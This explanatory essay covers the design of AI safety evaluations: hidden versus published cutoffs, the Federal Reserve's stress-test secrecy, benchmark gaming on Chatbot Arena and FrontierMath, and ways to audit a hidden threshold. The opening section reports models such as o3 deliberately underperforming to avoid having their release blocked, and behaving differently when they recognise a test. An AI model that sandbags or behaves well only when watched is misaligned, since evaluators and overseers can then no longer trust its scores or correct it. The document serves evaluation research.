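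Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because the researchers asked the models directly. They also found that the results depend on how the questions are worded and which model wrote the conversations. But models' internal activity also seems to differ between test prompts and ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical test on this activity could separate the two fairly well in all six models it studied.

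Training can unintentionally increase this awareness. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that during one stage of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. OpenAI suggests that reasoning about what earns a reward is useful in many tasks, so training reinforces it.

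In one OpenAI experiment, researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold on a test would block its release. In another version, scoring below the threshold would block it. Signs of awareness increased during training only when a high score would block release. The released o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% at the end of the earlier training stage. In this test, the model's behavior depended on which side of the threshold was favorable, much as a developer's would.

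Safety training may not fix the problem. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Some of the alignment training at least doubled the model's awareness of being in a test. Covert misbehavior became more common when the researchers removed this awareness from the model's reasoning, and rarer when they added it. A good score on such a test may therefore partly reflect the model's awareness that it is being tested.

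Other researchers found weaker effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much the same as when they didn't. It also cites evidence from Nayan and colleagues that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The size of the effect probably varies with the model and the test, so an evaluator can't apply the same correction to every score.

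Models' statements about tests are also an unreliable measure of whether they notice them. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found test awareness in the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Either the newer model noticed fewer tests or it mentioned them less often. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives some reason to suspect the latter. In the models it studied, the tendency to pursue rewards probably grew with reinforcement learning, but the readable signs of it didn't grow as much. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also cites evidence that knowing about evaluations can make models act more safely even if they never mention it.

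*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment. The model's outputs so often described the situation as a test that the evaluator considered the results unusable.

### How fast each defense wears out

| Defense | What repeated use can reveal | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cutoff | The cutoff | Each well-chosen answer halves the range |
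| Fixed hidden questions with exact scores | Which answers score well | Inflation grows with √(k/n) |
| Fixed hidden questions with the Ladder | Much less | Worst-case error grows with (log k / n)^(1/3) |
| New questions from the same source | What the source favors | Gradually, as the developer sees more questions |
| New random cutoff for each model | Only the published odds | Doesn't wear out |
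| Graded schedule | Nothing new | Doesn't wear out |

Fixed hidden questions can remain useful for a long time if the evaluator reports little. If the evaluator reports exact scores, ten times as many submissions require ten times as many questions to keep the possible inflation the same. By Blum and Hardt's lower limit, an ideal method would need only 1.5 times as many questions to go from 100 submissions to 1,000. The evaluator can't protect a hidden cutoff in a comparable way, because a release decision reveals whether the model passed.

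Random cutoffs and graded schedules can fail as gaming gets easier, even if developers learn nothing new about the rule. For example, if better training methods halve the effort needed to gain a cosmetic point, the narrowest workable band becomes twice as wide. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its developer gets the extra points without any effort and may not even know about the gaming, so no band is wide enough to deter it.

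## What secrecy cost in practice: the Federal Reserve's bank stress tests

A hidden rule can do harm even if it stays secret, because the people subject to it must act without knowing what it requires. There is little evidence of this harm from AI testing, but there is some from banking. For more than a decade, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed) tested whether large banks could survive a severe recession and kept most details of its models secret. In September 2026, after years of complaints and a lawsuit, the Fed adopted rules that let the public comment on the models.

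### What banks knew before the test

A bank's capital is roughly the part of its funding that comes from its owners rather than from depositors and lenders. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can survive a worse recession. In a stress test, the Federal Reserve estimates how much each bank would lose and earn in a hypothetical recession, then calculates how low the bank's capital ratio (capital divided by risk-weighted assets) would fall. The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks in June 2026 against a recession in which unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by 30%. It projected that the banks would lose more than $708 billion on loans and that their combined capital ratio would fall by 1.6 percentage points.

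The Fed told banks each year's scenario by February 15 and published their results in June, as the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains. The minimum capital ratio was also public, so banks knew the scenario and the cutoff but not how the Fed would calculate their results. According to Leitner and Williams's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), the Fed at first described its models only broadly. From 2019 it disclosed some equations and key variables and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still withheld the full models.

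The secrecy was never complete. Large banks also had to run their own stress tests on the Fed's scenarios, so every June they could compare their projections with the Fed's.

### Why the Fed kept its models secret

Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, argued in 2016 that full disclosure "would permit firms to game the system". Banks could choose assets to suit the model and take risks that the test measured badly. Suppose the model predicts that two kinds of loan would each lose 4% in a recession, but the bank knows that the kind paying more interest would lose 8%. A bank that has seen the model can switch to the riskier loans without hurting its test result. This is worse than a cosmetic gain on a safety test because the switch makes the bank more dangerous.

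Another American regulator had already tried full disclosure. Before the 2008 financial crisis, it published the model it used to stress test Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. In 2008 the test still showed that both had enough capital, and that same year the government had to take control of them. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, conclude that the test was wrong because the regulator never updated the model's statistical estimates while the rule was in force, and because its scenario assumed too mild a fall in house prices.

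Neither mistake follows directly from publication. A secret model can also be out of date, and outsiders are more likely to notice if the model is public. But this model was part of a formal regulation, so changing it required another public rulemaking. The case is better evidence that published models become outdated than that companies game them.

### How secrecy can make banks too cautious

Leitner and Williams asked whether the Fed was right to keep its models secret. In their theory, a bank can buy a safe asset or a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only an imperfect estimate from its model. The bank always wants the risky asset because other people bear part of the losses, while the regulator wants the bank to buy it only if its value in a crisis would be high enough.

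A bank that buys the safe asset always passes, but one that buys the risky asset passes only if the regulator's estimate is above a published threshold. If it fails, it must give up the asset and also suffers a loss, such as a fall in its share price.

If the regulator reveals its estimate of an asset in advance, the bank buys whenever the estimate is above the line and stays away whenever it is below. It does so even when it knows, from its own better information, that the estimate is too generous or too harsh.

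If the estimate is secret, the bank has to judge its own chances. Let G be what it gains by passing and F what it loses by failing. It buys the risky asset if

**chance of passing ≥ F / (G + F)**

Sound assets are more likely to get good estimates, so the bank now uses what it knows about which assets are sound. Its fear of failing has the same effect as the worker's dislike of risk in Ederer and colleagues' model.

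An invented example shows how the bank can become too cautious. An asset's value in a crisis ranges from 0 to 100, and society wants the bank to hold only assets worth more than 50. The regulator's estimates vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 10. The bank gains 3 by passing and loses 7 by failing, so it needs a 70% chance of passing to break even. The table gives the probability that the bank ends up holding an asset of each value.

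| Rule | Asset worth 40 (should avoid) | Asset worth 53 (should hold) | Asset worth 60 (should hold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate revealed, line at 50 | 16% | 62% | 84% |
| Estimate secret, line at 50 | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Estimate revealed, line at 45 | 31% | 79% | 93% |
| Estimate secret, line at 45 | 0% | 79% | 93% |

A secret line at 50 deters the bank from buying the bad asset, but also from buying the one worth 53, which has only a 62% chance of passing. The bank buys nothing worth less than about 55. Lowering the line to 45 fixes this, because the bank then buys assets worth more than about 50 and avoids the rest.

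Leitner and Williams prove that keeping the stress-test model secret is always better than fully disclosing it if the regulator can set the passing threshold freely. On their account, if a secret test makes banks too cautious, the regulator should make the test easier before it considers publishing the model.

### When a hint works better than silence

An easier test isn't always enough. Suppose a more eager bank gains 9 by passing and loses only 1 by failing, so it will buy any asset with at least a 10% chance of passing. To keep this bank from buying assets worth less than 50, the regulator has to raise the passing line to 63. A sound asset worth 60 then passes only 38% of the time.

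The regulator can do better by revealing part of what it knows. It might set the passing line at 55 and tell the bank only whether the estimate is at least 57. If it is, the bank is certain to pass and buys the asset, whatever the asset is worth. If it isn't, the bank can pass only if the estimate lies between 55 and 57, and it won't take that risk with an asset worth less than about 50. The asset worth 60 now passes 69% of the time, but the asset worth 40, which full secrecy would have kept out, passes between 4% and 5% of the time.

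In Leitner and Williams' theory, an easy, secret test suits banks with little appetite for risk, and a harder, partly disclosed test suits banks eager to take risks. But the regulator has to commit in advance to what it will tell banks. If it can't, it may have to choose between telling them everything and telling them nothing.

Leitner and Williams show that secrecy is also worse than full disclosure if banks differ enough and the regulator must use the same line for all of them. The cautious bank in the example needs a line at 45 and the eager one needs a line at 63. If both face 63, the cautious bank avoids everything worth less than about 68, while if both face 45, the eager bank buys assets worth as little as 32. Under full disclosure, both banks respond to the line in the same way.

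### Too much compliance or too little

Legal scholars had already studied the same caution in people who face vague laws. Craswell and Calfee (1986) show in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* that uncertainty can make people do either more or less than the law requires.

Suppose a company operates at a safety level of 76, each further unit of safety costs 1, and the fine for falling short is 10. If the law clearly requires 80, the company spends 4 to comply. If a court might apply any standard from 78 to 82, each unit within that range cuts the expected fine by 2.5, so the company goes to 82. If the court might apply anything from 70 to 90, each unit saves only 0.5, so the company stays at 76. The company therefore over-complies when uncertainty is slight and under-complies when it is great. A wide random band likewise discourages both gaming and real safety work, because each unit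 of improvement reduces the expected penalty by less than it costs.

Banks seem to have been cautious. They hold management buffers, which are extra capital above what regulators require. Fed governor Michael Barr predicted in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that banks would shrink these buffers once the test became more routine. He regarded that as a loss because the extra capital protects the financial system, though banks could otherwise lend the money or pay it to shareholders. Over-compliance with a secret test therefore has both a cost and a benefit, and the balance depends on whether the official requirement was high enough to begin with.

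The size of the cost is harder to estimate. The studies that Leitner and Williams cite find that stress tests changed how much banks lent and to whom, but they don't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of being tested. The closest evidence is from Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino (2016), who found signs that banks cut mortgage lending because they were uncertain about a regulation. But a vague regulation is different from a secret model, and banks had an interest in describing the secrecy as costly.

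### From a verdict to a sliding requirement

The Fed first stress-tested 19 bank holding companies in 2009 and began to assess large banks' capital plans under a 2011 rule (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). These plans include a bank's planned dividends and share buybacks. If the Fed objected, the bank might have to cancel payouts it had promised to shareholders. This was a notch, because a small difference in projected losses could decide whether the Fed objected.

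In 2020 the Fed replaced the quantitative verdict with a stress capital buffer, an amount of extra capital that depends on the test result. Its size is

**starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends**

with each term measured as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. If a bank starts at 12%, falls to 9% in the test and plans dividends worth 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5%. That comes on top of the ordinary minimum of 4.5%, so the bank needs a ratio of 8%, or more if it is one of the largest. The buffer can't go below 2.5%, so a bank already at that floor gains nothing from a better result. Above the floor, each tenth of a point of projected losses adds a tenth of a point to the requirement, with no sudden jump.

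The floor has a limited effect on gaming, because a better score still brings a large reward everywhere else on the scale. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, cutting the projected fall by a tenth of a percentage point frees $1 billion of capital. Barr's 2025 warnings about gaming concerned this graded rule, which had removed the cliff but still gave banks good reason to improve their results when they could do so easily.

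The change also made each bank's capital requirement rise and fall with year-to-year variation in the test itself. Under a pass/fail rule, a bank well above the minimum could ignore a result half a point worse than the year before, but under the buffer it had to hold half a point more capital. Banks complained about these swings as well as the secrecy.

There is little evidence on whether the buffer made banks safer. The Federal Reserve reports that tested banks' common equity ratios have more than doubled since 2009, but the buffer did not exist for the first eleven of those years, and other capital rules also changed. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports that banks' capital fell less in the 2026 test than in any other since the 2020 reform. The Fed attributed the smaller fall partly to higher interest income, which is unrelated to the form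 of the rule.

### How the secrecy ended

In December 2024, the Fed announced that it would propose to disclose its models and reduce the volatility of the requirements. Banking trade groups sued the Fed the same month. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjust outcomes. Michelle Bowman, who now leads bank supervision at the Fed, later said that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

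In September 2025, Barr proposed an alternative in which the Fed would stop using the results to set binding capital requirements, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*. This would reduce the reward for gaming the test and leave the Fed free to keep changing it. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that had sued, replied that his proposal would abandon the progress toward transparency. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the Fed's plans to make the buffer more predictable. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," she said, according to Banking Dive.

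In October 2025 the Fed published its model documentation and asked for comments. It also proposed to publish a draft of each year's scenario by October 15, finalize it by February 15, and release full model documentation by May 15, as Sullivan & Cromwell describe.

Barr voted against the plan. Like Tarullo, he expected banks to buy assets whose risks the models underestimate. If every bank favored those assets, the whole system would be exposed to the same mistake. He also expected banks to adjust their balance sheets temporarily to look safer, and to use short-lived hedges that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. He thought the comment process would weaken the test even without gaming, because banks would object only to whatever raised their requirements.

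The only large figure in Barr's dissent concerns changes to the models, not gaming. When the Fed proposed the disclosure, it also proposed new models for credit, market and operational losses. Barr calculated that these would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion across the banks. The Fed expected a new model of banks' income to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted it would. He also pointed out that the Fed accepted that gaming would increase but didn't estimate by how much, though he hadn't measured this either.

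In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) settled that year's stress test scenarios and kept banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. The June test therefore had no effect on any bank's capital requirement. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) dissented from both the scenarios and the freeze, objecting that the frozen buffers ignored banks' current risks and that recent model changes had made the test milder.

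### The final rules

The Fed adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr dissenting again. Shortly before, Bowman had said the changes would end "an opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable framework" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*). On December 3, the trade groups told a federal court in Ohio that they were dropping their case (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

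TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, describes the two rules. One has the Fed invite comments every year on its scenarios and any important changes to its models. The other has it average each bank's two most recent results from 2028 onward. The Fed expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the total. Arithmetic supports the first estimate. If results vary independently from year to year, a two-year average changes by half as much as a single result, because each new result has only half the weight. The drawback is that when a bank suddenly takes on more risk, its capital requirement reflects only half of the effect in the first year.

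The rules also include a defense against gaming. Banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. A bank that hedges against only one remains exposed to the other. This is similar to the two possible coding interviews in Hikri and Rosenfeld's example, except that the bank takes both tests.

### Applying the case to AI tests

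Leitner and Williams' argument for secrecy depends on the bank knowing more than its regulator. AI developers often know more than their evaluators, since they have seen how a model was trained and how it behaved in internal tests. A secret evaluation could therefore give a developer a reason to hold back a model that it privately considers dangerous, but only if the developer loses something by failing. When F is zero, the bank in the formula buys every risky asset, because it has nothing to lose by trying. A developer that can fail in private, make a few changes and resubmit is in nearly the same position. An evaluator that relies on secrecy should therefore limit the number of attempts and also either publish failures or impose a waiting period.

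Making the test easier is a more dangerous remedy for AI than for banks, because a developer can misjudge its own model. The bank in the theory knows its asset's value exactly, so it never buys the asset worth 40 under a secret test. If it wrongly believed that asset was worth 60, it would buy it, and lowering the line from 50 to 45 would raise the chance of passing from 16% to 31%. When an unsafe release could do great harm, the evaluator may prefer to leave the line where it is and accept that some developers will hold back safe models.

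The Fed can also correct a mistake more easily than an evaluator of AI models, who can't recall a model whose weights are already public. A bank with a poor result holds more capital and continues to operate, and the Fed tests it again later. The Fed can estimate losses from decades of loan records, while an AI evaluator has far less history from which to judge what a score means.

The annual comment process would probably be too slow for AI. Under the Fed's calendar, about eight months pass between a draft scenario and the results. A lab that submits four models a year could release two or three before a change to the test took effect. If the evaluator had to consult developers about every change, its test might become outdated, like the one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Developers, like banks, would also have reason to complain only about the parts of the test they find hard.

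An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by disclosing in stages, as the Fed did in 2019, but even published examples can change behavior. Leitner and Williams warn that when the Fed shows how its models treat hypothetical portfolios, banks may come to hold similar assets. Sample questions from a safety test could likewise lead developers to train their models on the same few cases. Disclosure is also hard to reverse. Barr noted that once the Fed had published its models, it couldn't take them back unless the models changed materially. An AI evaluator can write new questions after a leak, but if developers learn to exploit a scoring method it has published, it has to find another that works as well.

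## Is an uncertain threshold fair, and who checks the evaluator?

The banking groups that sued the Federal Reserve complained that its secret models were unjust as well as unpredictable. Developers could make the same complaint about an uncertain threshold, since luck decides some cases when the cutoff is random, and a hidden rule requires them to trust that the evaluator treats everyone alike and hasn't leaked the rule to anyone.

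### Equal odds, unequal results

Suppose two models both score 80, and the evaluator randomly draws a separate cutoff for each between 77.5 and 82.5. Each has an even chance of passing, so half the time one passes and the other fails only because their cutoffs differ.

The usual defense is that both developers faced the same odds. The philosopher David Lewis made a similar argument about criminal law in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). Courts punish attempted murder less severely than murder, even when only luck decided whether the victim died. Lewis compared this to a lottery in which every attacker runs the same risk of the heavier sentence, so in one sense the law treats them equally.

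A sharp threshold also leaves a lot to luck. If two models each have a true score of 80 on a 400-question test with a standard error of 2 points, each has about an even chance of reaching a published threshold of 80, so they too get opposite results about half the time. But the evaluator can reduce luck from measurement error by asking more questions, whereas it adds the randomness of a lottery on purpose.

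Lotteries are easiest to defend when a good is scarce. John Broome argued in *Fairness* (1990) that a lottery can be a fair way to allocate a good that people have equal claims to but can't share. Visas and places at a popular school are examples. AI releases aren't scarce in this way, because approving one model doesn't prevent another from being approved. An evaluator therefore has to defend the random draw as a deterrent, like a random search at an airport. The draw can do more harm than a search, because it could block the release of a safe model, while a search delays an innocent traveler by a few minutes.

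Courts often assign cases to judges at random, even though judges differ in how they rule, but a judge may not decide a case by tossing a coin. Adam Samaha discusses this contrast in *Randomization in Adjudication* (2009). By the courts' standard, an evaluator could more easily defend choosing the questions at random than choosing the cutoff at random.

Geary and Gouk suggest that randomizing could be fairer than a fixed rule that works only if qualified candidates game it. The honest developer whose safe model scores 81 always fails when the threshold is raised to 85, but has a 70% chance of passing under the random band. Randomizing compares less favorably with a published threshold of 80, which the same developer would certainly pass.

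The evaluator can remove the most obvious unfairness by judging models in batches. It sets a deadline, takes a fixed copy of every model submitted by then, and draws one cutoff for all of them. Two models at 80 then get the same result, and no model fails while a lower-scoring one in the same batch passes. Developers still have an incentive not to game the threshold, because they don't know the cutoff when they submit and the next batch gets a new one. However, a model that fails in March might have passed in June, and a low cutoff lets all the unsafe models in the band through at once.

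### Fair notice and reasons

Governments must generally give the people they regulate fair notice of the rules. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the US Supreme Court set aside a regulator's orders against broadcasters because the agency had not warned them before the programs aired that brief swearing or nudity could break the rules. The European Union's principle of legal certainty similarly requires rules to be clear enough for people to foresee their effects.

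A published band gives developers a good deal of notice, because they know that a score of 82.5 will pass, that 77.5 will fail, and what the odds are in between. With a hidden cutoff, they know none of this. A cutoff that the evaluator hasn't chosen yet can be even worse. Truong and colleagues distinguish an unspecified threshold from a hidden one, since developers can at least try to guess a number that already exists. For fairness, it matters more that an evaluator with no fixed rule can choose the number after seeing whose model is at stake.

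Public bodies also usually have to explain their decisions. The US Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies, with few exceptions, to state briefly why they denied a written application, and Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU bodies to give reasons. Regulation B, which covers US lending, is more specific. It requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons, and telling them that they missed the qualifying score isn't enough.

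These duties suggest what a rejected developer could reasonably expect, though they don't automatically bind a private benchmark or a laboratory's own safety team. Under a random cutoff, the evaluator can report a model's score of 79, the cutoff of 81, and the hazards on which the model lost the most points. But it can't explain why this model faced a cutoff of 81 when an equally safe one faced 78.

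When the questions are hidden, fully explaining a result would reveal them. The evaluator can instead report a score for each hazard, which shows an honest developer where to improve but also gives a dishonest one some help.

Geary and Gouk acknowledge that existing regulations may limit randomized rules in some fields, and suggest that lawmakers may need to reconsider those regulations. Their theorem is a weak basis for doing so because of the gap in its proof.

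### Who gets more tries at a hidden test

Secret questions are fair only if all developers know equally little about them. On Chatbot Arena, users write new prompts, so no developer sees them in advance. But a developer that can enter more models gets more practice.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is an audit of the platform by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Cohere, which competes on it. They combined records of about 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private models from Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but found none from academic laboratories.

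They then tested how much a second try can raise the best score. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine others between them.

LMArena, which ran the platform, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise.

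The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. The audit's summary gives a simulated gain of 100 points from testing ten versions, but its main text gives about 50 points from twenty. LMArena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. LMArena estimates that 50 tests with 3,000 votes add about 11 points, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. A model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of comparisons, compared with 57% for a 50-point lead.

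The dispute is partly about what counts as gaming. LMArena's 11 points measure luck, whereas the versions in the simulation really differ in how much voters like them. If a developer picks the version that voters like best, new votes will confirm its high score. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Singh and colleagues think this practice rewards models for suiting Chatbot Arena in particular. A safety evaluator should probably share their concern, since a model selected for its behavior on one test may not behave as well elsewhere.

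Developers that test more private versions also collect more data. When Cohere went from one private version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the platform's data, while 83 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) together received 29.7%. In a training experiment, they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this benchmark uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with real voters.

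LMArena denied favoring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many models as its system could handle, that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Large laboratories submit more models because they build more. Even under the same rules, a laboratory with 27 versions benefits much more than one with a single model. Software developer and blogger Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply did not address companies choosing their best result.

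The audit recommended publishing every result and capping private tests, for example at three versions per developer at a time. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten models at once, it would label the developer's score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. Arena's April 2026 policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions and see the results privately, but it marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. New votes remove the luck from a score, but the developer still has the data from the private tests and the advantage of having chosen among versions.

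### A developer that owns the test

FrontierMath, the benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, raises a different concern because OpenAI paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch, a research organization that tracks AI progress. OpenAI owns all the problems and can see the solutions to all but 50, for which it receives only the questions. Epoch can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

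Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that o3 scored 25.2%, against 2.0% for the best earlier model. It also cites a claim that more than 60 mathematicians had written problems without knowing of OpenAI's role. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer quotes Epoch's lead mathematician as saying that OpenAI had tested o3 itself and that Epoch hadn't yet verified the result. Epoch accepted that it should have told contributors more and promised that in future it would disclose funding and data access from the start.

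Later results give some evidence on whether the access inflated OpenAI's scores. The table compares results on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with results on problems that Epoch held back. The figures are from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| OpenAI model | Problems | Solved, OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, solutions held back |
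|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, they should do better on the problems it has than on those Epoch held back. On Tier 4 they did worse, though the held-back problems in that tier may be easier. GPT-5.4 Pro did better by 10 points on the easier tiers, but Epoch says neither of the model's gaps is statistically significant. Only 53 problems in the easier tiers have hidden solutions, so chance could easily produce a 10-point gap, and a real advantage of several points could go unnoticed.

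So there is little sign that OpenAI trained on the answers. The access was still unfair to its competitors, because only OpenAI could measure its progress on the real test and check the answers for mistakes. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12. If a release had depended on the score, a rival that failed because of a wrong answer key would have had no way to find out.

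### Holding an evaluator to a secret rule

An evaluator can prove that it followed a rule without revealing the rule beforehand. *Accountable algorithms* (2016) defines the goal, procedural regularity, as deciding every case under the same rule, announced in advance. It argues that outsiders can often check this even if they see only part of the system. A London School of Economics blog post compares the idea to procedural due process in law.

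Random draws need such checks too. *Accountable algorithms* uses the example of the US State Department's visa lottery. In 2011 the department had to cancel the draw because a programming error caused most of the winners to come from the first two days of entries.

Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes computer scientist Ed Felten's method for choosing which airline passengers to search. Each morning the security agency commits to a secret random number. At the end of the day it reveals the number, so the public can check that it, and not a guard's prejudice, determined who was searched.

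The digital version of the envelope is a hash function, which turns any text or file into a short fingerprint. Anyone can compute the fingerprint from the text, but finding a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. An evaluator with a hidden cutoff of 80 could use one as follows:

1. Before accepting any models, write down the cutoff followed by a long random string of characters.
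2. Publish the fingerprint of that text somewhere the evaluator can't later change it, such as a newspaper.
3. When a developer submits a model, record the fingerprint of the model's files.
4. Test the model, tell the developer whether it passed, and publish a fingerprint of its score, made with a new random string.
5. At the end of the year, retire the cutoff and publish it with the scores and all the random strings.
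6. Let anyone recompute the fingerprints and check that every model at 80 or above passed and every other model failed.

The random string matters because there are only 1,001 possible cutoffs from 0.0 to 100.0. Without it, a developer could compute the fingerprint of every cutoff in well under a second and see which one matches.

A random cutoff is even easier to check. After publishing a model's score, or the fingerprint of its score, the evaluator can roll two ten-sided dice in public to get a number from 0 to 99. The cutoff is 77.5 plus 0.05 times that number. Because the roll is public, everyone would see if the evaluator went back to a sharp line at 80.

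### What the fingerprints can't prove

Matching fingerprints show that the evaluator didn't change the cutoff after seeing the models. They don't show that 80 was a sensible cutoff, or rule out that the evaluator chose it to keep out a company whose scores it could predict. They also don't show that the cutoff stayed secret, because the evaluator could have told one developer the number and still followed every step correctly.

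The scores could also be wrong if the answer key contains errors or the evaluator runs one company's model with less computing power. The published fingerprint would then accurately record a bad score. An evaluator that publishes several fingerprints could later open whichever suits it, so it has to publish exactly one for each testing period. It could still refuse to open that one, so the rules would need to include a penalty for refusing, such as giving every rejected developer a free retest.

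The model's fingerprint has a similar limit. It can show that the weights a company publishes are the ones the evaluator tested. But when a company runs the model on its own servers, customers can't see the weights to check them against the fingerprint.

The process is also slow, since a developer that fails in January can't check the decision until the end of the year. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes using zero-knowledge proofs to let the public audit secret records against secret rules. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, an evaluator could use one to prove immediately that a model's score was below the cutoff, without revealing either number. But the developer would still learn that it failed, which helps it locate the cutoff.

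### Auditors, old questions and appeals

Someone has to see the secret material to check whether the questions are good and the scores are right. A confidential auditor could inspect the questions, rerun a sample of tests, and look for signs that a developer had seen the questions. The auditor's independence matters as much as the evaluator's. Truong and colleagues contrast two organizations that keep their test data private. NIST, the US standards agency, tests face-recognition systems from any company that wants to take part, and has no commercial stake in the results. Scale AI ranks AI models but also sells training data to companies that build them, so its clients may train on tasks resembling its tests.

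The evaluator can also publish questions after retiring them. More people could then find mistakes in them, and a rejected developer could see what its model got wrong. But developers would also learn what kinds of question the evaluator prefers.

Appeals let a developer get a mistake corrected before it blocks a release. They should cover errors in the questions, the scoring or the procedure. A developer shouldn't get a new draw just because the first was unlucky, since extra draws help unsafe models pass. If the evaluator upholds an appeal, it should correct the score and compare it with the original cutoff. Developers will appeal only against errors that hurt them, and correcting only those errors would gradually make the test more lenient, so the auditor also needs to review some of the models that passed.

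### Public design, private content

The Stanford-led proposal by Truong and colleagues to keep test content private and make the test design public is a compromise between secrecy and trust. Some people they describe want full openness, arguing that any hidden part favors whoever has privileged access. They would deal with memorization by constantly adding new tests. Others want full secrecy because they think AI models can memorize so much that only hidden tests give reliable results.

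The proposal answers some of the complaints about notice, because a developer would know what the test is supposed to measure. But Truong and colleagues would keep scoring thresholds private, so the developer wouldn't know what score it needed. They are less clear about the scoring method, which they list as private content in one place while calling for public scoring criteria in another.

For a release decision, the evaluator should publish the cutoff or band so that honest developers have a target. It should keep the questions secret, because they are harder to learn than a cutoff.

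Truong and colleagues also conclude from Chatbot Arena's troubles that evaluators should keep the rules for combining and reporting results private. This seems wrong for reporting rules. Developers could publish only their best scores because the platform didn't publish the others, and outsiders had to collect thousands of comparisons to find out how many versions each company had tested. Publishing a record of every attempt, along with the rules on how many are allowed, would make such selection much easier to spot.

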